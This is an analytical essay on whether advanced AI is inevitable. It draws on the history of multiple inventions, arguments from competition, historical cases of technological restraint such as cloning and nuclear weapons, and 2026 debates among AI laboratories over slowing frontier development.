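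This largely reconciles Potter's results with the lower rates. The main inventions of a period would probably have been made by someone, while most of the detail depends on who happens to work on it. Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people look for them. Potter's sample includes some of these, such as electrical induction, and still has many multiples, but it can't include an important idea that everyone missed.

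### Shared sources and rival claims

Some inventions that appear independent are copies. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently began after studying a sample of Goodyear's. The method of preserving food that Peter Durand patented in England seems to have been Nicolas Appert's. Potter excluded cases like these when he could identify them, but he generally trusted historians who called two efforts independent.

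Inventors who work separately can also depend on the same earlier person. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population. Their agreement is good evidence that someone would have found the theory without Darwin, but weaker evidence that anyone would have found it without Malthus, although Kelly believes other naturalists would have.

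Patent law distorts the record further by giving people a reason to claim priority. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else had applied first. A rival with an earlier model or notebook could win a valuable patent. Bell's company and Western Union, which owned the rights to Gray's work, spent millions of dollars on their dispute before it ended in 1879. People make such claims mostly about profitable inventions, because they have little reason to dispute who invented a failure.

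Many of the claims are nevertheless true. Kelly reports that the economist Adam Jaffe studied priority disputes and found that both sides could prove they had working models within six months of each other in 45% of cases, and within a year in 70%. The study covered only inventions that had led to a dispute, so the percentages don't apply to inventions in general.

Patent law can also hide multiples, because an inventor who finds an existing patent has a strong reason to stop and may leave no record of the attempt. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, notes that several teams can share the credit for a scientific discovery but not for a technological invention. The patent record therefore contains both inventions wrongly counted as multiples and multiples wrongly counted as single inventions, and nobody knows which error is larger.

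### Inventions that came late

If prerequisites were enough, inventions would follow soon after them. In a second study, Potter used Claude, an AI model, to estimate how much earlier each of a wide range of inventions could have come. According to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), most could not have come much earlier. For example, powered flight needed a light, strong engine, which did not exist until about 1880, so the earliest realistic date was the late 1880s. The Wright brothers flew in 1903. This overall finding is some of the best support for the claim by Barnett and colleagues that invention usually follows quickly.

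There were exceptions. According to the study, the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete arrived very late relative to their earliest feasible dates, and canning and the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns automatically, arrived quite late. The first stethoscope, in 1816, was a rolled-up sheet of paper. Chemists had known about ether for about three hundred years before surgeons began to use it as an anaesthetic in the 1840s.

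Such delays are easy to overstate. According to The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, a missing part, material or manufacturing process can hold back an invention whose basic idea looks simple. The earliest bicycle, for example, was mostly wood but apparently had brass bearings. The same blog's *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?* adds that an invention also needs a market. Some delays remain unexplained after such checks. The historian Anton Howes looked for a technological, economic, legal or social barrier to the flying shuttle, a weaving device of 1733, and found none.

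These cases show that an invention can be possible for generations before anyone makes it. The inventions all arrived eventually, so they are not counterexamples to eventual arrival. But the only known delays are those that have ended, because nobody can list the inventions that are possible today but unnoticed.

### Societies that developed apart

Nearly all the inventors on the lists lived in connected societies. Comparing societies that had no contact is a better test because it comes closer to running history twice. Barnett and colleagues point to the Aztecs, whose ancestors had been separated from those of the Spanish for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519. Both peoples irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out cities in grids, used currency and built in stone. Both had a monarch, nobles, tax officials and a standing army.

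The similarities are real, but the essay omits the differences. The Spanish had steel, guns, printing presses and ocean-going ships, which the Aztecs lacked. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on small clay figures but did not use wheeled vehicles, probably in part because they had no animals to pull them. The Spanish did not invent the number zero, one of the essay's examples, but got it from India by way of the Arab world. The comparison suggests that farming societies tend to develop similar solutions to similar problems over thousands of years, but it doesn't show that they reach the same technologies at anything like the same time.

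Kelly tried to measure how similar the order of invention was across regions, using a catalogue compiled by the archaeologist John Troeng. It lists 53 prehistoric innovations that arose independently in three regions (Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia together with Australia). Twenty-two of them also arose in the Americas. The order of invention had a correlation of 0.93 across the first three regions and 0.85 across all four, where 1 would mean an identical order.

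These figures are high, but the catalogue includes only innovations that all three regions made, so an innovation that one region missed could not lower the correlation. Some of the order is also necessary, since textiles require thread and sewing, but Kelly mentions other sequences with no obvious explanation, such as pottery always preceding metalwork. His example of the blowgun could support either side. People in Southeast Asia and in the Americas invented nearly identical versions, with similar darts and poisons, but by his account nobody anywhere else did.

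Modern conflicts have separated researchers for shorter periods. During the First World War, according to work Clancy reviews, the share of citations that scientists gave to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics drifted further apart every year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans had hardly explored. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis described getting help from a Soviet colleague on a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years. Yet the opening of Soviet mathematics had no dramatic effect on the overall quality of mathematics. Either the most important ideas had already crossed the border, or both sides had found them.

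Secret nuclear research in the Second World War is a case of strong convergence. Six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each derived the four-factor formula, which physicists use to work out whether a chain reaction will sustain itself. All six started from the same published physics, since the discovery of nuclear fission had become public early in 1939. But only two teams built the formula into their experiments, while the other four treated it as mere theory.

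### What the loss of one inventor would change

Multiples are good evidence that important inventions rarely depend on one person. Historians have listed 23 people who made incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison. Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson thinks somebody else would have found even the theory of relativity, though at least ten years later. When many people are working on a well-known problem, losing one inventor probably delays the solution by years or, less often, decades.

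The evidence is strongest for an idea or a first working example. The inventor Danny Hillis told Kelly that for every invention that lasts, perhaps 10,000 people think of it, ten build a working version, and one persuades the world to adopt it. These numbers are rough guesses, but in Potter's two totals, too, multiple efforts were more common than multiple successes. The form of the invention also remains open. Kelly himself regards the electric light bulb as inevitable, but not Edison's version of it.

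Many well-funded groups are pursuing advanced AI with similar methods, so the loss of any one researcher or company would probably not prevent it. Barnett and colleagues need a stronger conclusion, that the technology will arrive even if whole societies decide against it. Multiples can't establish this, because the inventors shared more than the prerequisites for their invention. Hall and Héroult both lived in countries where anyone was free to look for a cheap way to make aluminium and could expect to profit from finding one. We can't tell from their story what would have happened if both countries had forbidden the search. For that part of their case, Barnett and colleagues rely on rivalry between nations and the failure of past bans.

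## The argument from competition, and technologies that were held back

According to the argument from competition, whole societies might be unable to decline a technology that gives its adopters a decisive advantage in war or trade. A country that declines it will lose power to countries that adopt it, and a company that declines it will lose customers. The losers must then copy the winners or disappear, so the technology spreads either way. Vernor Vinge applied this reasoning to AI in 1993.

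The argument has two steps. At least one rival must build the technology, and that rival's advantage must then force the others to follow. The first step is enough for a first working example, but wide use requires both.

Rivals can end up with a technology that none of them wanted. Suppose two countries can each build a weapon or abstain. If both abstain, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both build, each gets 2. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by building, whether or not the other builds, so both build and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get by both abstaining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

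The result depends on how much a country gains from being the only builder. If the weapon also endangers its owner, so that being the only builder is worth 2.5 instead of 4, a country that trusts its rival to abstain does better by abstaining too. Restraint can then last, as long as each side can check what the other is doing.

### Dafoe's account of determinism

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, explained how competition could make technological change follow a fixed course. He noted that critics mostly use the label "technological determinism" to dismiss other people's claims, but he thought determinism was a valuable perspective.

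A person can believe that technology shapes society without believing that it develops by its own logic, or the reverse. For example, someone may think that investors freely choose what to build but that their choices transform everyone's lives. Someone else may think that inventions come in a fixed order but change society only slightly. The historian Thomas Hughes took an intermediate position, arguing that people can easily redirect a young technological system, but that it gains momentum as it acquires factories, trained staff and customers.

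Part of the disagreement comes from the word "technology", which Dafoe also examined. It can mean only machines, or also the skills and organisations that make them work. In the wider sense, the claim that technology shapes society is almost trivially true, because technology then includes part of society.

Dafoe's opponents are constructivists, who hold that social groups and their choices shape technology. He argued that both sides can be right under different conditions, most importantly at different scales of analysis. A historian who studies one company over five years finds people choosing between designs, while one who studies whole continents over five centuries finds trends that nobody chose.

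Japan shows how the scale matters. Its Tokugawa rulers tightly controlled firearms for about 250 years, and Japanese gun-making fell far behind Europe's. This was a real choice, and it lasted because Japan was at peace and had little contact with foreign powers. In 1853 an American naval squadron arrived and demanded that Japan open its ports. Within a few decades the country had modern rifles, a conscript army and a steam navy.

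Dafoe called his proposed mechanism military–economic adaptationism. On this view, economic and military competition "constrain sociotechnical evolution to deterministic paths", where "sociotechnical" refers to machines together with the social arrangements around them. Societies differ in their technologies and institutions, and competition favors some combinations over others. Less successful societies imitate their rivals or lose to them, so the survivors come to resemble each other, even if every ruler had a choice.

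He treated this as a special case of a more general theory, sociotechnical selectionism, in which other pressures, such as consumers' tastes, religious authority or domestic politics, might also decide which technologies survive. The outcome would then depend on people's values, as constructivists believe. The dispute between the two schools becomes a factual question about how strong competition was at a given time and place.

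Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, provide some evidence on that question. They studied how fast nearly 160 countries adopted 20 important technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, over about 200 years. Countries adopted the technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. Their proposed explanation is that established industries lobby against new technology that threatens them, and that leaders overcome this resistance when they fear foreign rivals.

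This supports the claim that competition speeds up the spread of technology. But the study covers the adoption of existing technologies, so it doesn't show that competition guarantees invention. The study also implies that competitive pressure rises and falls with world politics. Anyone who uses Dafoe's mechanism to call a technology inevitable must therefore assume that competition will stay strong until the technology arrives.

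### Ten actors with a 10% chance each

Simple arithmetic supports the first step of the argument, that somebody will build the technology. If each of n actors independently has a chance p of building it within a decade, the chance that at least one does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten actors each have an independent 10% chance of developing a technology in a given decade, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. The technology will probably arrive that decade even though any given actor will probably abstain. If the odds stay the same for five decades, the chance rises to 99.5%.

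The formula assumes that the actors choose independently. But the same treaty may bind them all, or they may buy a vital part from the same supplier. In every row of the table below, each actor still has a 10% chance on average of building the technology, but the chance that at least one does varies widely.

| How the ten choices are linked | Chance that at least one builds it in a decade |
|---|---|
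| Independent | 65% |
| A treaty has an even chance of holding; each actor's chance is 1% if it holds and 19% if it fails | 49% |
| All ten need one supplier, which has a 40% chance of selling; each actor's chance is then 25%, and otherwise zero | 38% |
| All ten follow a single decision | 10% |

The supplier matters even more over long periods. If its decision is permanent, the chance of arrival can never exceed 40%, no matter how many actors try or for how long. A treaty that only makes building unlikely is weaker. Even if it holds for 50 years, a 1% chance that each actor builds the technology in a given decade adds up to about a 39% chance of arrival.

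Shared fear can make a technology either less or more likely to be built. If an accident frightens all ten actors and cuts each one's chance of building it to 2%, the chance that at least one does falls to 18%. If they instead fear each other, perhaps only because each believes that the others will build it, and each one's chance rises to 30%, the chance that at least one builds it rises to 97%.

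These probabilities are invented, and nobody has reliable figures for a real technology. But they show that having many possible builders doesn't make arrival nearly certain if a few decisions control them all.

### Delay, redirection and abstention

People can hold back a technology by delaying it, by redirecting it so that a different version arrives, or by abstaining permanently so that it never arrives. Manufacturers redirected refrigeration, for example, when they replaced the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer and kept making refrigerators.

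Only permanent abstention would contradict the claim that a technology will arrive eventually, and no historical case can prove that abstention is permanent, because somebody may still build the technology later. A 40-year delay contradicts only the claim that the technology was bound to arrive within those 40 years. Past cases can show how long restraint has lasted and which of the four grades of arrival it prevented.

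The table applies these tests to seven cases that people often cite in this debate. For a weapon, "wide use" means that many countries have it or that armies regularly fight with it.

| Technology | Grade prevented | For how long | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | First working example, meaning a confirmed birth | About 30 years since the first cloned sheep | Other fertility treatments, for most purposes |
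| Nuclear power | Wide use, in some countries | In Italy since 1990, in Germany since 2023 | Coal, gas, hydroelectric, wind and solar power |
| Supersonic airliners | Wide use | About 50 years | Slower jets |
| Biological weapons | Wide use in war | Since 1945 | Nuclear and conventional weapons |
| Nuclear weapons | Wide possession, and use in war | Since 1945 | An ally's nuclear protection, for some countries |
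| British industrial machinery | None; the ban may have slowed its spread abroad | Until 1843 at the latest | Hand production, at much higher cost |
| Strong encryption | None; controls slowed its wide use | Mainly the 1990s | Weaker encryption |

Human cloning is the clearest case of a technology that people could probably have developed but did not. Scientists in Scotland cloned the sheep Dolly in 1996, and others have since cloned monkeys and early human embryos. Many countries ban cloning people, and no cloned baby has been confirmed. But this restraint has been easy to sustain, because few people want a clone.

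Supersonic airliners are weaker evidence of restraint. The US Congress stopped funding an American model in 1971, and regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, mainly because of the noise. But Concorde also burned a lot of fuel and carried only about a hundred passengers, so airlines might have rejected it even without a ban.

The United States ended its biological weapons program in 1969, and an international convention banning the weapons came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran the largest program in history. The ban therefore did not stop the Soviet Union from building working weapons, although no country is known to have used them on a large scale since the Second World War. Armies had reasons besides the ban to avoid them, since germs act slowly and can infect the side that releases them.

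Whether nuclear weapons were held back depends on whether we mean their development or their spread. Nobody prevented the first bomb, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on to build tens of thousands. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

The two clear failures were both export controls on technology that people could take abroad as knowledge or software. Britain banned the export of textile machinery from the 1770s, but skilled workers could still emigrate with their knowledge of how the machines worked. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, emigrated in 1789 and helped to build similar spinning machines in Rhode Island. Two centuries later, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and investigated the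 programmer Phil Zimmermann for three years after his encryption software spread abroad. It dropped the case in 1996 without charging him, and relaxed most of its export rules by 2000.

In both cases, a single country tried to control something that already worked and that people could memorize or copy at almost no cost. They provide little evidence about a technology that nobody has built yet and that requires large, expensive factories.

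### How researchers chose their cases

Seven famous examples can't show how often restraint succeeds. Researchers on two projects have looked for more. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, collects cases in which someone expected to gain substantially from a technology but declined it for ethical reasons or because it would harm others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching written work, then chose promising ones to investigate.

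AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group had investigated by October 2023: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere) and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It also lists about a dozen cases that the group considers plausible but has not investigated, including airships, fracking and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

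AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Yet opposition from climate scientists and campaigners has prevented most of the research. Scientists treated the subject as taboo for years. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. Evidently, a small scientific community can hold back a technology at an early stage, and a few of its members can end the restraint.

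Nuclear power shows how a delay can prolong itself. At first, each doubling of total capacity cut the cost of new plants by a constant fraction. From about 1970, companies built fewer plants because of regulation and public opposition, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. High costs then discouraged further construction.

AI Impacts also points out the main weakness in its evidence, which is that the benefits to society were large but it is unclear how much of them any one actor could have captured. A vaccine company, for example, would not have earned the full value of the lives saved by finishing a month earlier. The competition argument is about advantages to the adopter, so these cases count against it less than their total value suggests.

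The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has compiled a longer list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he says many need much more investigation. *Paths Untaken* (2022), his Verfassungsblog essay introducing the project, includes nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and radiological "death dust" weapons, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned. It also says that most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that countries started or considered came to nothing.

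Both projects searched for cases of restraint, just as Ogburn, Thomas and Merton searched for multiples, so neither can show how common restraint is. Some of the technologies they list may have simply failed rather than been held back. Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century partly because buyers considered petrol engines more masculine, but the batteries of the time also stored far less energy than a tank of petrol. Nuclear-powered aircraft were costly and dangerous, and long-range missiles did much of the same job.

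Maas thinks people are more likely to underestimate restraint than to overestimate it. A new weapon is conspicuous, while a weapon that nobody built may be mentioned only in a footnote. When a government abandons a project, historians may also conclude that it could never have worked. Underestimating and overestimating restraint both seem plausible, and nobody has measured which error is larger. Measuring this would require a list of technologies that looked feasible and valuable at some past date, chosen without regard to what happened to them later.

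### Can any case count against the argument?

Barnett and colleagues anticipate many of these examples. They reply that the argument should be tested on technologies that have "unique, irreplaceable capabilities" and bring quick, overwhelming advantages. Nuclear power fails the first condition because coal and gas also generate electricity. Human cloning fails the second because any competitive benefit would take decades or centuries to appear. They concede that people may delay or regulate a technology that meets both conditions, but they think humanity cannot give it up entirely.

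The distinction is reasonable. People give up little by declining a technology when something else does the job nearly as well, so we can't infer much from restraint over cloning about restraint over a decisive weapon. But it is hard to decide which technologies have overwhelming advantages, because nobody can observe the advantages of a technology that nobody has used. The claim can't be refuted if its defenders say that the advantages must have been too small or too slow whenever people abstain, and that they were overwhelming if people later adopt the technology.

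The time limit raises a similar problem. Barnett and colleagues discount cloning partly because it has been feasible for only about one human generation. By that standard, no technology that became feasible after the 1990s could count against their argument yet, even if people have held it back.

Supporters could make the claim testable by fixing the conditions in advance. They could ask military planners or investors to rate the advantages of a proposed technology, then state how many years every capable country would have to forgo it to refute the claim. For past cases, historians could use assessments written before anyone knew the outcome. Geoengineering might be a useful but imperfect case. Nothing else is likely to cool the planet within months, but many countries would share the benefits, so its adopter wouldn't gain an overwhelming advantage over rivals.

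Barnett and colleagues prefer the example of nuclear weapons, which allows a partial test of the argument. The weapons were unique and gave an immediate military advantage. Several countries built them, as the argument predicts. But many others that could have built them chose not to, and some of these, such as Germany and Japan, became among the richest countries in the world.

A supporter can reply that Germany and Japan relied on American nuclear protection, and that Russia invaded Ukraine after Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s. Both points have some force, but the first implies that an alliance can substitute for a weapon. The nuclear record is good evidence that someone will build a decisive weapon in a world of hostile powers, but much weaker evidence that every country must then acquire one.

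### The dispute over slowing AI

Barnett and colleagues expect AI to meet both of their conditions. They argue that it could raise productivity in nearly every industry, so any nation that rejects it will quickly fall far behind. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, similarly wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in early 2026 that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was untenable, because the recipe for building it was simple and authoritarian countries would continue even if democracies held back.

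People who think restraint is feasible point to the small number of organisations involved. A few companies train the most capable models. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips they use, and the Dutch company ASML has been the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest features on such chips. Advanced AI therefore looks more like the ten actors with one supplier than the ten independent ones. This advantage could shrink, because companies already own millions of chips, better methods reduce the number needed for a given result, and China is building its own chip industry.

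Past cases give mixed guidance about AI. AI Impacts suggests that the lessons of nuclear power will apply better if powerful AI requires large facilities that inspectors can find. But a data centre that trains an AI model may be hard to tell from one that updates a search engine. Partly restricting AI might also not be enough, since a single very capable system could endanger the whole world, whereas the risks of nuclear power grow with the number of plants. Maas adds that a technology is easier to abandon when its payoff is distant and uncertain and it yields no profitable products along the way. AI companies, by contrast, already sell to many customers.

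In July 2026, senior staff at several leading AI laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research.

On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. They included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, all direct competitors of Amodei's company, Anthropic.

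Amodei's plan relied on coordination, because a company that slowed down alone could lose its position. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes several levels of possible international agreement. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require countries to test models before release, and the hardest would limit how fast AI systems could develop improved versions of themselves. Amodei compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

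Not everyone supported the plan. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported "pacing" but said this did not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid. President Trump also resisted the idea, and the White House did not want to lose the American lead over China.

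On 18 September, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They did not object to a company slowing down on its own. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the laboratories, or at least enable them. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption.

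The lawsuit shows that competition among companies in one country is partly a product of law, although supporters of the competition argument often present it as outside anyone's control. Antitrust law limits what rivals may agree to, and a legislature can change those limits or impose the same slowdown on every company. No legislature has that power over rival countries, so the argument is stronger when applied to competition between countries.

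The measures that followed were small. In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that after training each model that advanced the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it for research on improving future models. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days wholly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's approach to slowing a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop.

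Amodei still considers a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to cooperate. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it.

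Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody has settled what "pacing" means or how to enforce it. The proposals range from a two-week wait to a slowdown of many years, and even the longest would leave open whether anyone could prevent advanced AI permanently.

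## Fisher and Severini's analysis of predictions about AI

Most people who argue about whether to slow AI take for granted that it will soon be able to transform society. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, examine the assumptions behind that belief through a historical and conceptual analysis of selected authors. They did not collect and score forecasts, so their study can show which assumptions underlie predictions about AI but not how often those predictions come true.

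Fisher and Severini start from a May 2023 statement in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and many other signatories warned that AI might cause human extinction. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, responded as if the experts all agreed, but experts disagree even about whether AGI will transform society, which is a separate question from whether the change would be good or bad. A transformation of society belongs to the last of the four grades of arrival, large social effect, but several of the study's arguments concern whether anyone can build AGI at all.

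### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists", and people who doubt it "skeptics". They divide each camp into a strong and a weak form:

- Strong transformationalists are certain that the change will come. The study's examples are Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil, Sam Altman and Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI.
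- Weak transformationalists, such as Nick Bostrom, think the change is likely.
- Weak skeptics accept long-range prediction but dispute the usual models or growth rates. Theodore Modis is the main example. Another is the systems theorist Graeme Snooks, who accuses Kurzweil of unscientific history and wants a more dynamic model.
- Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu, think that nobody can usefully predict technology so far ahead.

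Only the strong transformationalists claim that AGI is inevitable. Strong skeptics need not claim the opposite, that it will never come. Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years, and someone who agrees with that limit can still think that AGI might arrive in fifteen. Fisher and Severini also count the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn as strong skeptics, although their objection is different. In the 1980s they questioned whether anyone could build a mind from non-biological parts or understand consciousness at all.

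### Vinge's three mechanisms

The strong form goes back to 1983, when Vinge made the first claim in print that a technological singularity was bound to come. He wrote that nobody could yet predict the process that would bring it about, and that this was "not important".

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) proposed three mechanisms. Progress would keep accelerating, as it had in computer hardware. Machines more intelligent than people would then set off the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good had described. Competition would keep anyone from stopping, because a country that banned an advance in automation would ensure that someone else got it first. Fisher and Severini note that competition was new to Vinge's argument in 1993. They propose adding a "competition explosion" to the intelligence and speed explosions that the philosopher David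 Chalmers had described.

Fisher and Severini read Vinge as claiming that these mechanisms made the transformation inevitable, but he was more guarded. He wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", and allowed that it might be impossible. Some researchers suspected that the brain had up to ten billion times the computing power of 1992 hardware. If they were right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work. This sign that the Singularity would not happen did not appear, since the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* also lists a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

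He therefore claimed that people will be unable to refrain from building superhuman intelligence if it is feasible. Only competition, of the three mechanisms, supports this directly. The other two explain why progress might be fast, but people could still decide to stop it. His timing also remains open, because besides giving the date of 2023, he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

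### Bostrom's use of surveys

In 2009 Bostrom wrote that a transformation like the one Vinge expected depended on technological development continuing and superintelligence being feasible. He thought both conditions likely but not certain. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and instead concluded from surveys of experts that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by the middle of the century.

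Fisher and Severini suspect that this reintroduced the arguments Bostrom had declined to accept from Vinge and Kurzweil. They believe the idea of a singularity was widespread among AI researchers at the time, so the experts may have been repeating those arguments. They also point out that in one survey only 31% of those invited replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run.

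Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives enough detail to check this complaint. In 2012 and 2013 they invited 549 people to say when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years after that. The table gives the median answers of the four groups they polled.

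| Group | Replies | Year by which such a machine has a 50% chance of existing | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% |

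The two conference groups make up the 68%, but they leaned different ways. People at the philosophy conference were often critical of claims that AI would progress easily, and one of its main speakers was Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of the field. Leaving out both groups moves the date from the overall median of 2040 to about 2050, still the middle of the century. The answers about superintelligence differ much more between groups, so the complaint is stronger there.

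People who thought the question foolish may also have declined to answer. Dreyfus refused, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three answers. These did not suggest that non-respondents expected later dates, but three are too few to show much.

It is less clear that the respondents got their views from the singularity movement. Fisher and Severini quote the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wrote in 2007 that the vast majority of AI researchers were deeply skeptical of optimism like Kurzweil's. An audience poll at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College is consistent with his claim. Of 123 people, 81% thought that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do so. Simulating every aspect of human intelligence is a harder test than doing most jobs, but the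 contrast with the later survey suggests that the results depend heavily on who is asked. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group's later surveys recruited researchers through publication venues, using two at first and six in 2023.

Even a perfect sample could not have supported the claim that arrival is inevitable. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", which rules out much of what could prevent arrival. Under that assumption, 28 of the 170 respondents still answered "never" when asked by what year the chance would reach 90%. Müller and Bostrom also stressed that they wanted to measure opinion, not to obtain well-founded predictions.

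### Altman and Suleyman

Fisher and Severini find the strong form again among the heads of AI companies. In his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman called the coming changes "unstoppable". They join this word to his phrase "unimaginably great", as if he had thought both equally certain. Clark (2023) quotes more of the passage in an online forum post, *Moore's law for Everything*. Altman first proposed taxing capital and distributing wealth to citizens, then wrote that the future "can be almost unimaginably great". He was certain that the changes would come but thought a good result depended on policy.

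Altman renewed the argument from growth curves in a February 2025 essay that Willison (2025) quotes. He wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, compared with a doubling every 18 months under Moore's law. But a falling price mainly helps an existing technology spread, so it is weak evidence about when AI will reach a level of ability that no system has yet.

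By 2026 Altman no longer wrote as if nobody could slow AI down. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called for an international organisation that would make it possible to slow frontier development when needed. They described the incentives of commercial and national competition as "hard to escape", which is a weaker claim than "unstoppable". In August, Albergotti (2026) wrote in *OpenAI needs to hit pause* that OpenAI was slowing its work on frontier models because of safety concerns.

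Fisher and Severini find two explanations in Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* (2023) for why progress must continue. Sometimes exponential growth seems to be a property of technology itself, and sometimes it results from demand, falling costs and the incentives of inventors and executives. They object that the first explanation treats "technology" as a single being with its own fate. The second can be checked against evidence, but it makes progress depend on conditions that people can change.

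In the extract printed in Porchlight Books' *The Coming Wave* (2024), Suleyman describes a "seemingly immutable law" that almost every foundational technology becomes cheaper and easier to use and then spreads widely. He adds that stopping or even controlling the coming wave of AI and synthetic biology appears impossible. His law is about how technologies spread, so it doesn't show that anyone will build AGI. It is also nearly true by definition, because people call a technology foundational only after it has spread. Supersonic airliners, for example, could not have joined ploughs and telephones on his list, because they never came into wide use.

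This law supports calling Suleyman a strong transformationalist more than his other statements do. Suleyman (2025) says in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave* that decisions at the source "can still shape outcomes", although inventors soon lose control of how people use their work. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) rejects the idea of a race to AGI and writes that people should reject any technology that fails to advance human civilisation, which assumes they have a choice.

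### Whether a machine can be intelligent

Fisher and Severini argue that any view of AI's future must answer three questions, at least implicitly, and that science cannot prove any of the answers. They first ask whether non-biological intelligence is possible and whether we would recognise it.

If intelligence can come only from biological evolution, then artificial intelligence is impossible by definition. The study also raises the frame problem, the difficulty of picking out the facts that matter in a situation without an endless list of rules about relevance. It concludes that intelligence is more an abstract concept that depends on the observer's beliefs than something measurable.

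Most of this does not matter if arrival means that a system can do certain things. Müller and Bostrom deliberately defined their machine by its behaviour. If it could do most jobs as well as people, employers could use it whether or not it understood anything. Searle's best-known argument even allows for such a machine. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese but correctly answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, and concluded that correct answers do not prove understanding.

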